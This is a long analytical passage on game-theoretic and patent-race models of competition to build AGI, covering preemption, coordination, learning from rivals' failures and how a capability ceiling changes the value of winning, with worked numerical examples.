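The preemption threshold compares leading now with following now, and leaves out what a country might gain if both waited for safer technology or better information. Tan's algebra shows that a larger shared catastrophe does not deter a country that expects to be preempted, but not that fear of preemption outweighs a large value of waiting. Weeds included both forces and found that either can outweigh the other.

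One of Tan's formulas also needs correcting. The printed condition for the suicide region to exist contains *V*, but neither threshold depends on the current value of the prize, so whether one is below the other can't depend on it either. The two thresholds imply that the region exists whenever

D > IS / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

In the example, the right-hand side is only about 3. If the winner takes everything, any positive *D* is enough. For most values of *V*, the corrected condition is easier to meet than the printed one.

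### Doubt about the prize

Tan assumes that AGI is possible. The model is easy to extend to a possible ceiling, though the extension is not in Tan's paper. Suppose the prize and the catastrophe can arise only if there is no ceiling below the decisive level, which has probability *p*, while the leader pays *I* in either case. The preemption threshold becomes

V_P = I / (p(1 − 2S)π)

It doubles from about 21 to about 42 when *p* is 0.5, and is 208 when *p* is 0.1. *D* still cancels, because a lower *p* makes the catastrophe less likely for both the leader and the follower. But only the leader pays to deploy, and a lower *p* makes it less likely to get anything in return.

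In this model, doubt about the prize can therefore restrain a race even when fear of a larger catastrophe cannot. A government that halves its estimate of *p* should demand a prize twice as large before racing, but deciding that a catastrophe would be twice as bad gives it no new reason to hold back.

The restraint is weaker if the leader can recover its money. Suppose that, under a ceiling, selling ordinary AI services would still earn back 8 of the 10 it spent. At a *p* of 0.5, the preemption threshold would be only 25. So a company with many paying customers may race almost as hard as if it were sure there was no ceiling, because it would lose little if there were one.

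### Believing that one's own AI would be safer

*D* does not cancel if a country thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Let π₁ be the probability that its own AGI is safe and π₂ the probability for its rival's. If the winner takes everything, Tan's preemption threshold becomes

V_P = (I − D(π₁ − π₂)) / π₁

With *I* at 10, *D* at 100 and both probabilities at 0.6, the threshold is about 17. If the country puts its rival's probability at 0.55, the threshold falls to about 8. At 0.5, it falls to zero, so the country would rather deploy an AGI with no economic value than let the rival go first. Tan calls this extra reason to deploy, *D*(π₁ − π₂), the "saviour premium". It grows with *D*, so among countries that think they are safer than their rival, those most worried about catastrophe have the strongest reason to race. Both sides can believe they are the safer one, though at least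 one of them must be wrong.

Tan attributes this reasoning to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. All three have justified building advanced AI partly by arguing that it would be dangerous to leave it to others. Their statements are weak evidence of their motives, because the argument also suits anyone who wants to build AI for profit.

A lower *p* weakens this motive too. With a ten-point safety advantage and a *p* of 0.5, the threshold rises from zero back to about 17. The motive also depends on the rival going ahead. If the rival would otherwise hold back, a country that deploys a slightly safer AGI creates a risk of disaster that would not otherwise exist.

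### If neither side deploys

That last condition applies to the whole model. Tan's follower faces the same risk of catastrophe as the leader because the leader has already deployed. For a country still deciding, it may also be possible that neither deploys. The table shows one country's payoffs in the original example, with *V* at 50 and *p* known for certain. If both deploy at once, each has an even chance of being the leader, and only the leader pays *I*.

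| Choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival deploys |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deploy | −23 | −30 |
| Hold back | 0 | −37 |

This is a coordination game. As Tan says, a country's best reply to a rival that deploys is to deploy, but if the rival holds back, the country does better to hold back too. Deploying is better whatever the rival does only when *V* is above the survival threshold of 93, and the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. So if both countries choose once and at the same time, mutual restraint can be stable in Tan's suicide region but not above the threshold.

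Tan could reasonably reply that if both countries expect *V* to pass 93 eventually, each will expect the other to deploy then, and will want to deploy just before. The reasoning about building a day earlier then applies again, and can bring deployment forward until *V* is only 21. But this depends on both countries believing that *V* will pass 93. If both knew that a ceiling would keep *V* below 93, neither would have to fear that the other would one day profit from breaking the peace. A lower *p* could therefore help to preserve restraint as well as raise the preemption threshold.

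### When a larger catastrophe helps cooperation

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between baseline development, the restrained option, and accelerated development, which gives less priority to reducing risk. One or the other is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is *x*, less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss *c*, which represents catastrophic risk.

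Against a rival at baseline speed, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) through its better chance of being first, but it also brings the cost *c* on both countries. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, the countries are in a coordination game. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the left-hand side is 16. The table uses these numbers to show one country's payoffs for two values of *c*.

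| Shared cost and choice | If the rival stays at baseline | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---:|---:|
| *c* = 10: accelerate | 66 | 50 |
| *c* = 10: baseline | 60 | 34 |
| *c* = 30: accelerate | 46 | 30 |
| *c* = 30: baseline | 60 | 14 |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 16 whatever the value of *c*. The rival has already made the catastrophe possible, so the loss from it cancels, as in Tan's model. If the rival stays at baseline, a country can avoid that loss by staying there too, and with *c* at 30 it should. The two models give different results on whether danger deters a country from accelerating because Tan considers a country whose rival will go ahead regardless, while Abraham and colleagues also consider one whose rival might not, in which case holding back can prevent the danger.

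A high *c* makes cooperation stable but does not guarantee it, because mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium. With *c* at 30, a country should stay at baseline if it thinks its rival is more than 53% likely to do the same. With *c* at 100, that threshold falls to 16%. Cooperation therefore requires less trust when the potential catastrophe is worse. Abraham and colleagues stress the need for ways to verify what a rival is doing, since trust without evidence may not last.

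Waiting is harder to justify when there are more rivals. Suppose that *c* is 30 and a developer has five rivals, each with an independent 85% chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is only 44%. If one rival accelerating is enough to cause the shared cost and the other payoffs stay the same, the developer should accelerate, even though it should wait if it faced only one of these rivals.

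Cooperation in this model also does not require a pause, because the countries can avoid the shared harm entirely by developing AGI at baseline speed. If even careful development carried a serious risk of catastrophe, keeping to that speed would not be enough, and the countries would have to agree to stop.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, considers the case where each country trusts its rival to stop. It assumes that building superintelligence brings either victory or doom, and that nothing happens if nobody builds it. Mutual restraint is stable once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the threshold, because neither country expects the other to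 race.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the motives for racing. It argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology. The paper calls this a trust dilemma, in which states that care most about survival should prefer to cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation as they accumulate.

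### Cooperation when AGI may be impossible or far off

Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI will arrive, and suggest relaxing that assumption in later work. If the prizes and the shared cost both depend on there being no ceiling, then *p* multiplies both sides of their inequality and the type of game does not change. But accelerating also costs money, which a country loses even if there is a ceiling. Suppose it costs 5 and *c* is 10. Accelerating then gains 6*p* − 5 against a rival that stays at baseline and 16*p* − 5 against one that accelerates. Above a *p* of about 83%, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 31% and 83%, it is a coordination game, and below that both countries should stay at baseline whatever the other does. Moderate doubt about AGI can therefore make cooperation possible even when the catastrophe is too small to do so by itself.

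Timing has a less predictable effect. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries invest over many rounds, earning ordinary returns until AGI arrives. If each country has to keep to one speed throughout, cooperation is stable when

((1 − n)/n) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < R

Here *n* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. *R* is how much more a country earns per round, when its rival stays at baseline, by also staying at baseline than by accelerating.

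Leaving out the cost of 5, suppose *c* is 10 and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, baseline development must earn at least 6 more per round to make cooperation stable. If the chance is 10%, it only has to earn 0.7 more. In this case, cooperation is easier when AGI is further off, provided that caution is also more profitable in the meantime.

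In a commercial race for customers, accelerating may well be more profitable than staying at baseline. With *c* at 30 and a 50% chance of AGI per round, the danger is immediate enough that both countries stay at baseline even if accelerating would earn up to 14 more per round. If the chance falls to 10%, they stay at baseline only if accelerating earns less than about 1.6 more. A government or company that thinks AGI is very dangerous but far away may therefore race for ordinary profits.

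## Patent races in which nobody knows whether the invention is possible

In the race models so far, a rival matters because it might win the prize. But its research also provides evidence about whether the breakthrough is possible. If three developers try for two years to make the same breakthrough and all fail, each should lower its estimate of *p*, and if one succeeds, the other two learn that it can be done. Economists have studied both effects in patent races, in which firms compete to be first with an invention.

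### When everyone knows the invention is possible

In the classic model, from Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays for its research with a single sum at the start. A larger sum buys a higher constant hazard rate of discovery, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. If a firm's hazard rate is *h* and its rivals' rates add up to *a*, its chance of winning is *h*/(*a* + *h*). Loury found that each firm invests less when it has more rivals, because it is less likely to win. The first discovery still comes sooner on average, because more firms are looking for it. Each firm also invests more than would be best for all of them together, since it ignores the harm to its rivals' chances.

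Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, model firms that pay for research continuously until one of them succeeds. A firm with more rivals expects a shorter race and therefore fewer years of payments, so it spends more per year.

Rivalry raises total effort whether firms pay for it every year or once at the start. As an illustration, suppose the prize is worth 100, the interest rate is 5% and a hazard rate of *h* costs 100*h*². If firms pay that sum every year, a lone firm chooses a hazard rate of 0.18, two rivals choose 0.35 each and three choose 0.40 each. If they pay it once at the start, going from two firms to three lowers each firm's choice from 0.35 to 0.33 but raises the total from 0.71 to 0.99.

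### When a small lead ends the race

No firm is ever ahead in these two models, because a firm's past research does not affect its present chance of discovery. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that such a contest is not really a race. They let that chance, the hazard rate, rise with experience, and assumed that research is profitable for one firm but not for two that both continue it until the discovery.

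In that case, a firm that starts even slightly late should give up at once. If both firms carried on, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make staying worthwhile even against a rival. The follower, not yet at that point, would have to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything in the meantime. It gives up even if its chance of winning is almost as high as the leader's, because it can never become the more likely winner.

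A follower that might overtake the leader has a reason to stay in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues found that overtaking is possible if the research has several stages, because a lucky follower may complete a stage first, or if firms see each other's progress only after a delay. In their example with delays, a firm can advance one step per period at a low cost or two steps at a higher cost. A follower two steps behind quits. A follower one step behind sometimes hurries, in case the leader is going slowly, and the leader sometimes hurries to keep its lead. If the prize is 100, the fast pace costs 10 and the slow pace costs 4, a follower one step behind gives up 88% of the time when the leader has one step left.

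### How failure lowers *p*

Now suppose that the invention is possible with probability *p*₀. If it is possible, each of *n* firms makes it at a constant hazard rate λ.

An impossible invention is certain to produce no success in *t* years. If the invention is possible, one firm fails for *t* years with probability e^(−λt), and *n* firms working independently all fail with probability e^(−nλt). Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the invention is possible after *t* years of failure:

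p = p₀e^(−nλt) / (p₀e^(−nλt) + 1 − p₀)

The numerator is the probability that the invention is possible but everyone has failed. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the invention is impossible. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2016) uses this formula for two firms.

Suppose *p*₀ is 0.7 and λ is 0.3 a year. After one firm has failed for two years, the numerator is 0.7 × e^(−0.6), or about 0.38, so *p* is 0.38/(0.38 + 0.30), or about 0.56. If three firms have each failed for two years, *p* is only 0.28.

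| Years without success | *p* with one firm | *p* with three firms |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.06 |

Only the total number of firm-years matters, so three firms learn three times as fast as one. But this holds only if each firm knows that the others have failed and the failures are independent. If all three firms try nearly the same method, they learn little more from three failures than from one.

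### When firms give up

A firm should continue as long as a year of research is worth more than it costs. If the prize is *V* and research costs *c* a year, this means

pλV > c

With a prize of 100 and a yearly cost of 10, a firm should continue while *p*, the probability that the invention is possible, is above one third. Starting from 0.7, *p* falls to that level after 5.1 firm-years of failed research, so a lone firm quits after 5.1 years and three rivals quit after 1.7 years. Both do the same total research before quitting, and in both cases, if the invention is possible, there is a 21% chance that they give up before anyone makes it.

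A larger prize makes firms more persistent. If the prize is 1,000, they should continue until *p* is about 3%, which takes 14 firm-years of failure. A developer that expects an enormous prize from reaching the decisive level may therefore continue long after it begins to think success is unlikely.

In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, Malueg and Tsutsui (1997) let firms choose how much to spend as their beliefs change. As failures accumulate, firms become more pessimistic, cut their spending and may leave the race. (Two online databases print "as time passes with success" in the abstract, which must be a slip for "without success".) At a given level of optimism, firms tend to spend more when they have more rivals. But the number of firms also affects how quickly they become pessimistic, so Malueg and Tsutsui could not say in general whether a firm in a crowded race spends more at any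 given time. In the example above, each of three firms might well spend more than a lone firm in the first year and less in the third.

The rule that a larger prize prolongs research can also fail if firms benefit from each other's discoveries. Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, study a two-stage race in which firms are unsure whether the project is viable. They find that firms may stop too early when the product is very valuable, because each would rather let others experiment. A fall in the product's value can therefore lead to more research.

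### When a rival succeeds

A rival's breakthrough is bad news for a firm that wants to win, but it also shows that the breakthrough is possible. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, summed up the second effect as "If you can do that, why not me?" In Choi's model, either effect can be larger.

The balance depends on how doubtful the firm was beforehand. Suppose two firms must each complete two stages, and the first to finish both wins. Nobody knows whether the first stage is possible, but if it is, so is the second. Both firms complete any possible stage at the same hazard rate, and neither quits. Before either has completed a stage, each firm's chance of winning is half the probability that the first stage is possible.

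Then the rival completes the first stage. The firm now knows that the stage is possible, but it has only an even chance of completing it before the rival finishes the second. If it does, the two are level and it has an even chance of winning from there, so its overall chance of winning is 25%. The rival's success therefore lowers the chance of winning from 35% to 25% for a firm that gave the first stage a 70% chance of being possible, but raises it from 15% to 25% for a firm that gave it 30%. A firm that was about to give up might now stay and spend more.

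This gives the successful firm a reason to keep quiet. Choi suggests that the model may help explain why firms sometimes shelve innovations, and Song and Zhao worked out when a firm should conceal a success. In their model, a firm that solves the first stage can publish the solution for a reward, but its rival can then use it too. If the solution comes early, the firm publishes, because the rival would not leave for a long time and might find the solution itself. If it comes late, the rival is probably close to quitting, so the firm conceals the solution and hopes to have the second stage to itself. Rivals are therefore least likely to hear of a success when they are discouraged, which is when the news would help them most.

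Secrecy also makes a rival's silence less informative. If *p*₀ is 0.7 and both stages have a hazard rate of 0.3 per year, two years of a firm's own failure reduce *p* to 0.56. If the rival would have announced a first-stage success, its silence reduces *p* further, to 0.41. If the rival would have announced only a finished product, *p* falls only to 0.53, because the rival may already have solved the first stage.

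Song and Zhao also found that two competing firms can be less likely to complete a project than one working alone. This happens when the first stage is probably possible but research is expensive, because each firm fears it has fallen behind and quits too early. They suggest that a defence ministry should sometimes give such a project privately to a single firm.

### What firms learn when a rival quits

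Firms often have private evidence about whether a project will work. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) models a race between two firms that each start with a private signal about how promising the project is. After that, each firm sees only whether anyone has won and whether its rival is still in the race.

While its rival stays in the race, a firm can infer that the rival's signal was fairly good. When the rival quits, the firm learns that the signal was worse than it had assumed, and may quit immediately and regret that it didn't leave sooner. Moscarini and Squintani call this the "survivor's curse".

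A rival's decision to stop can make a developer much less confident that an invention is possible. Suppose two developers each think a method has a 50% chance of working, and each secretly runs a pilot that gives the right answer 70% of the time. A developer whose pilot succeeds raises its estimate to 70%. If it assumes that its rival is continuing because the rival's pilot also succeeded, its estimate is 84%. When the rival stops, the developer learns that the rival's pilot failed. The two results cancel out, and its estimate falls to 50%. If it needs an estimate of at least 60% to continue, it will stop the same day, although nobody has produced a new result.

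If both firms' signals were public, the firm with higher costs or less efficient research would normally leave first, and the other would continue for a while. Moscarini and Squintani therefore treat nearly simultaneous exits by very different firms as a sign of private information. They also mention the "fifth generation" computer projects of the 1980s, in which Japan, the United States, Britain and a European programme all tried to build massively parallel machines. All four gave up in the early 1990s, when the few machines they built failed commercially. Massively parallel chips later became the standard hardware for AI, so a joint retreat is weak evidence that an idea can never work.

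### Hidden dead ends

A firm may also learn that a line of research is hopeless and hide this from its rivals. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that can work on a risky project or a safe one. Research on the risky project eventually produces either a valuable invention or proof that the project is a dead end. A firm that finds a dead end secretly switches to the safe project and gains a head start on it while its rival is still working on the risky one.

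This causes two kinds of waste. A firm may spend months on a project that its rival already knows to be hopeless. Or it may take the rival's long silence as a sign of a hidden dead end, and abandon a project that would have succeeded. If the rival's hazard rate is λ and the firm has found nothing itself, its belief that the risky project is good falls to

p = p₀ / (1 + (1 − p₀)λt)

The rival would have announced a success, so after *t* years of silence, the rival has either found nothing or found a dead end and moved on. The dead end becomes the more likely explanation as time passes. The firm learns nothing from its own lack of results, because Akcigit and Liu assume that good and bad outcomes take equally long to find.

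The model's numerical example uses figures based on the drug industry. A risky drug has a 17% chance of success and is worth $1.4 billion, while a safe one is worth $87 million. The firm with slower research abandons the risky drug after 36 months, by which time its estimate of the chance of success has fallen from 17% to about 6%. On average, one firm wastes 9.6 months and the other 11.4 months on projects the rival knows are dead ends. A successful risky drug costs an average of $499 million to develop, compared with $382 million if the firms shared what they knew.

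Even if the safe project's return exceeded its cost by only $1, secrecy would reduce the combined value of the firms' research by 12%, because that dollar would give each firm a reason to hide its failures. If the safe project were worth nothing, neither firm would gain by hiding them.

Akcigit and Liu propose that a mediator collect deposits from both firms and use them to pay whichever firm first reports a dead end. The firms could not easily sell each other this information, because a buyer who had seen it would no longer need to pay for it. The scheme works only if firms can prove their failures, which is easier for a toxic drug than for a training method that might have worked with more data or a better engineer.

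### How AI differs from a patent race

A patent race ends with one success, and each year without one makes it less likely that the invention is possible. No AI developer has reached the decisive level, but this is weak evidence of a ceiling below it, because few people expected anyone to have reached it by now. If the hazard rate over the past two years was 0.02 for each of three developers, their failure lowers *p* from 0.70 to 0.67. The formula works better for narrower questions with early deadlines, such as whether a particular training method will pass a particular test within a year.

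Progress in AI also comes in degrees, so a developer can learn from results well short of the decisive level. Suppose the chance of clear progress in the next year is 90% if there is no ceiling below the decisive level and 60% if there is one. If *p* starts at 0.70, a year of clear progress raises it to 0.78, and a year without clear progress lowers it to 0.37. Because *p* can rise before anybody wins, the prediction that it falls steadily until then fails for AI. The plateau after GPT-4 was close to a year without clear progress, and the fall to 0.37 is a reasonable response to such a year if the two percentages are right. But both percentages are guesses, since nobody has seen AI reach a ceiling and then counted how often progress continued just before it.

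Choi's argument fits AI well because developers regularly publish intermediate successes. A new model puts its developer ahead, but rivals also learn from it what is possible, so it should encourage those who most doubted the method. Some recent releases have had this effect. However, rivals often get the signal late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose internal capabilities become visible and profitable only after a deployment lag. The lag also makes it harder for rivals to agree on a pace.

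Revenue before the finish weakens the prediction that pessimistic firms will leave. Suppose that by staying in the race, a developer earns an extra *w* a year from better products. It should then continue while

pλV + w > c

With the earlier prize of 100 and yearly cost of 10, a developer that earns an extra 5 a year can continue until *p* falls to one sixth, after 8.2 firm-years of failure instead of 5.1. If the extra revenue covers the whole cost, the developer should never quit, whatever it believes about the decisive level. Only revenue that depends on continued research counts, because a developer could keep selling its existing models after it stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) replaces the single prize with profits that continue through the race, rising with a firm's own technology and falling with its rivals'. With these payoffs, the main question is how far firms will push the technology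 before they stop.

For the same reason, a small lead is unlikely to make the other developers drop out. The result of Fudenberg and colleagues holds only if two firms cannot both make money and the follower cannot overtake. AI developers can earn money in second place, they learn of each other's internal progress late, and a new method can let a follower jump ahead. All three make it worthwhile for followers to stay in the race. The result might apply again near the decisive level, if a lead there became permanent and the prize were too small to cover two developers' costs.

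The classic finding that more rivals mean more total effort probably still holds, but it depends on how easily developers can copy each other. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, found that additional rivals increase research when a patent gives perfect protection, but may reduce it when imitators also earn something. Even when imitators earn as much as the inventor, firms do some research, because a firm that only waits risks that no rival ever makes the invention. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a contest of this kind to AI laboratories that also share a risk of catastrophe. In its central calculations, the research share is 11% with two laboratories, 50% with three, and 95%, the highest the model allows, with four or five. The steepness of this rise depends on the chosen numbers, but its direction matches Lee and Wilde's result.

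The survivor's curse could affect AI even if no company ever leaves the industry. If a leading developer stopped training larger models and concentrated on selling applications, its rivals would learn something about its private results and might lower *p* sharply. They should lower *p* if the developer stopped because larger models had disappointed, but raise it if the developer stopped because an unreleased model was alarmingly capable. Rivals who cannot tell which reason applies may draw the wrong conclusion from a pause, so a developer that pauses for safety has to explain its reasons convincingly.

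AI developers have the same motive as drug companies to hide their failures, since a rival that repeats a failed training run uses chips and staff that it could have used to catch up. A developer that allows for this secrecy will not be too optimistic on average, but it will learn about a ceiling more slowly than if rivals published their failures. One that counts only published successes will overestimate *p*. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) adds that a firm that cannot see that its rival has quit may stay in a hopeless project too long.

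The case for making firms disclose their failures is weaker in AI. Akcigit and Liu count faster discovery as a benefit, which is reasonable for drugs. But if reaching the decisive level could cause a worldwide catastrophe, a scheme that saved developers a year of dead ends would also give safety researchers a year less to prepare. Failed safety methods are better candidates for compulsory disclosure, because a developer that unknowingly relies on one endangers its rivals as well as itself.

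## How a ceiling changes what it is worth to win

In most models of patent races, the prize has a fixed value that every firm knows. In AI, the value of winning depends on whether capability has a ceiling. If it does, the leader eventually stops improving and its followers catch up, so being first earns extra profit only until then. If it doesn't, the leader may stay ahead, or use its own AI to pull further ahead. A developer's estimate of the winner's advantage (how much better it is to finish first than second) therefore depends largely on what it believes about the ceiling.

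The table compares the AI capability of a leader and a follower three months behind it, on three illustrative paths. Capability here means how much research each side's AI can do.

| Leader's path | Follower's capability as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|
| Reaches a ceiling | 100% after three months |
| Doubles every year | 84% throughout |
| Doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on | 89% at first, 50% after 21 months, 25% after 23 months |

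On the accelerating path, the follower never falls more than three months behind, but the leader's AI improves so much in that time that the gap in capability becomes enormous. No process could speed up like this forever, though a few doublings might be enough for the leader to dominate. The path also requires AI to greatly speed up AI research, which sceptics of an "intelligence explosion" dispute.

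A lead can be valuable without making a developer dominant. If being ahead earns a developer an extra $12 billion a year, a three-month lead at a ceiling is worth $3 billion, because rivals then catch up. If capability keeps doubling every year, the leader earns the $12 billion every year that it stays ahead. The newsletter Interconnects describes something similar in today's market, where the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and open models remain in "perpetual catch-up". At a ceiling, the leader could no longer sell models that do new tasks.

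### How quickly followers catch up now

The easiest followers to measure are developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a broad capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

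These figures depend on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day. Leads of a few months are not new, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its own. Epoch AI similarly estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025 and a lag of four months for January to May 2026.

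The lag is longer for some skills. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the best open model for hacking and other cybersecurity tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, probably in part because developers can prepare for a test they have seen.

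A lead in released models currently lasts between about two and ten months, depending on the measure. This is good evidence against lasting dominance at today's level of capability, but it doesn't show what would happen at a higher level. A steady lag of three months is consistent with every path in the table until the leader reaches a ceiling or starts to accelerate.

The lag also depends on how the leaders behave. Followers can study a model that its developer sells, and sometimes train on its answers. A developer that expected its next model to bring lasting power might keep it private, and followers would then lose that help. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lead is longer than the measured one.

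### A model with an adjustable prize

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat the winner's advantage as a variable. They ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in almost all economically relevant work, could be in a country's own interest. Two countries each choose to race or to pause. The result depends on four quantities:

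- The capability gap, Δ, is the leading country's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything, as in some of Tan's examples.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, falls on both countries. A safe win is worth 1, so a *C* of 3 means a catastrophe three times as bad as winning is good.
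- The last quantity, σ, is what they call technological uncertainty.

If both countries make the same choice, the leading country's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

With a gap of 0.2, the leading country wins 88% of the time if σ is 0.1 and 73% of the time if σ is 0.2. A country that races against a pausing rival gains speed worth 0.15 on the same scale as Δ. But if a racing country wins, it loses control of its AI 15% of the time, whereas a pausing country that wins never does. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers.

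For a country whose chance of winning is *P* when both choose the same, pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1

It is the best reply to a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

The table applies these formulas to two equally capable countries.

| *W* | σ | Mutual pausing is stable if *C* is above | Each pauses whatever the other does if *C* is above |
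|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.0 |

In the top row, both countries race if *C* is below 1.6, a situation that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in Trust, a coordination game. Above 8.9, they are in Safe Harmony, and both pause.

The fourth situation, Subversion, requires one country to be ahead. Suppose the gap is 0.2, σ is 0.1, *W* is 1 and *C* is 2. The leading country should pause even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway and racing would put that win at risk. The rival should race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

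A ceiling that lets followers catch up lowers *W*. In the table, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.3 makes mutual pausing stable at any *C*. Restraint should therefore be easiest when the ceiling is high enough to permit a catastrophe but low enough for followers to catch up, because *C* is then large and *W* is small. If the ceiling is too low to permit a catastrophe, countries can race for ordinary profits without endangering the world.

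The model may make pausing look better than it would be in reality. In the model, a country that pauses can still build superintelligence first, and if it does, it is certain to build it safely, so "pausing" here means pacing that always succeeds. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding more countries would shrink the range in which pausing is rational.

They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers and a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. But *C* measures the catastrophe relative to the value of winning, so news that AI is more powerful than expected can raise both the fear and the value of winning without changing *C*.

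### Doubt about feasibility or luck in the race?

Roussel and colleagues conclude that certainty about the feasibility of superintelligence encourages racing, while moderate uncertainty widens the range in which pausing is rational. The table is consistent with this if σ measures doubt about feasibility. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the *C* needed to make mutual pausing stable and lowers the *C* needed for unconditional pausing from 8.9 to 2.2.

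But in the equations, σ measures luck. The two countries' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them builds superintelligence however large σ is, even if both pause. A larger σ only makes the result more like a coin toss. When the countries are equally capable, one that races alone wins 82% of the time if σ is 0.1, and 68% of the time if σ is 0.2. Because racing improves a country's chances less when σ is larger, it is less worth the risk of catastrophe.

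Modelling real doubt about feasibility requires *p*, which their model leaves out. Adding *p* changes none of the thresholds in the table, for the same reason that it didn't change the type of game in Abraham and colleagues' model.

The thresholds move only if racing also costs money. Suppose it costs 5% of the value of a safe win whether or not there is a ceiling, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. Mutual pausing is then stable when *C* is above 1.2 if *p* is 1, above 0.8 if *p* is 0.5, and at almost any *C* if *p* is 0.25. So Roussel and colleagues are probably right that doubt about feasibility favours restraint, but because of something their model leaves out, which is that a country is less willing to pay for a race when it doubts the prize is attainable.

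### When a small lead decides the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, use almost the same formula and interpret it more carefully. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and each gives up some performance to make its work safer. A state with performance *k*₁ beats a rival with performance *k*₂ with probability

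1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The decisiveness of the race, *m*, equals 1/σ. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins 62% of the time if *m* is 5 and more than 99% of the time if *m* is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a little safety work can greatly improve the chance of winning.

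This suggests a partial defence of Roussel and colleagues. Someone who trusts the scaling laws expects capability to keep rising and the developer with the most computing power to lead, so both *p* and *m* are high. Someone who thinks further progress needs an undiscovered idea should lower both. The same evidence can therefore change both doubt about feasibility and the role of luck in the race, even though they are different things.

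Emery-Xu and colleagues also ask what happens when states learn how capable their rivals are. The news can have two opposite effects:

- If the states are far apart, they compete less. The follower has little chance, and the leader has little to fear.
- If they are close, they may cut safety drastically to get ahead.

Suppose a state gains 0.15 in performance by dropping all its safety work. If *m* is 50, this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 99.9% if it was level with its rival, but still leaves it almost no chance if it was 0.3 behind. If *m* is 2, a state that was level raises its chance only to 57%. Emery-Xu and colleagues accordingly find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. AI developers can see from published test scores that their rivals are close, so if the scaling laws make this race decisive, publishing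 those scores may be making it more dangerous.

Ignorance also causes harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein, who said after the Second World War that he would not have supported the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

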